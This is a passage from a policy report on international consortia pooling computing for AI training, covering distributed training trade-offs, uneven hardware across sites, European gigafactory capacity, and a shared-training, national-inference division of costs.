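When the researchers kept total training the same but halved the number of times the sites merged their weights, the result was about a third worse. Sites with slow connections may therefore have to choose between waiting for the network and accepting a worse model. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method did well with infrequent exchanges in early tests, which suggests that how much infrequent merging hurts results depends on the method and the model.

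Uneven hardware caused the other problem. The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. The same could happen in the invented consortium, where A has 60,000 chips and B and C together have 40,000. If A received half the data and B and C shared the other half, A would finish in two thirds of the time. It could then wait, leaving its chips idle for a third of the run, or continue with few updates from B and C. Giving A 60 percent of the data would help, as long as both groups kept working at the expected speed.

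The trials do not show that pledged machines can train a leading model. The AI Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than summer 2027, if it has found enough computing, data and money. It says the project may at first adopt an existing open model, then switch to models the consortium owns once it has the means. The project therefore expects to need joint ownership of the model, even though each partner keeps its own computers.

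Juijn and colleagues rejected spreading chips across all participating countries as too inefficient for large training runs. They recommend one to five linked campuses instead. Companies that now train across sites take a similar approach, using a few very large ones.

States are also limited to pledging the machines they have. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Europe and its partners could probably train frontier models in the next few years by coordinating existing and planned capacity. They assumed there would be five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. But EuroHPC's 2026 tender provides for only three of that size, and governments will get only a share of the computing time. The paper's conclusion now looks too optimistic for Europe, unless governments buy much more of the capacity than they plan to.

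Pledges are enough for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions. As Abecassis and colleagues point out, the cost of using a model grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training it does not. Countries therefore have reason to pay for their own users' computing and share the cost of training. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose roughly this division. National laboratories or companies would share the first and most expensive stage of training, then each country would adapt the model and run its own version in local data centers.

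A, B and C could divide their work the same way, with a jointly owned cluster for training and pledged machines for everything else. Pledges would also let them start sooner, because researchers could use A's chips for small experiments and for preparing data while B built its data center. Leicht's budget similarly includes about 25 billion dollars to rent chips and take over public supercomputers until the project's own clusters are ready.
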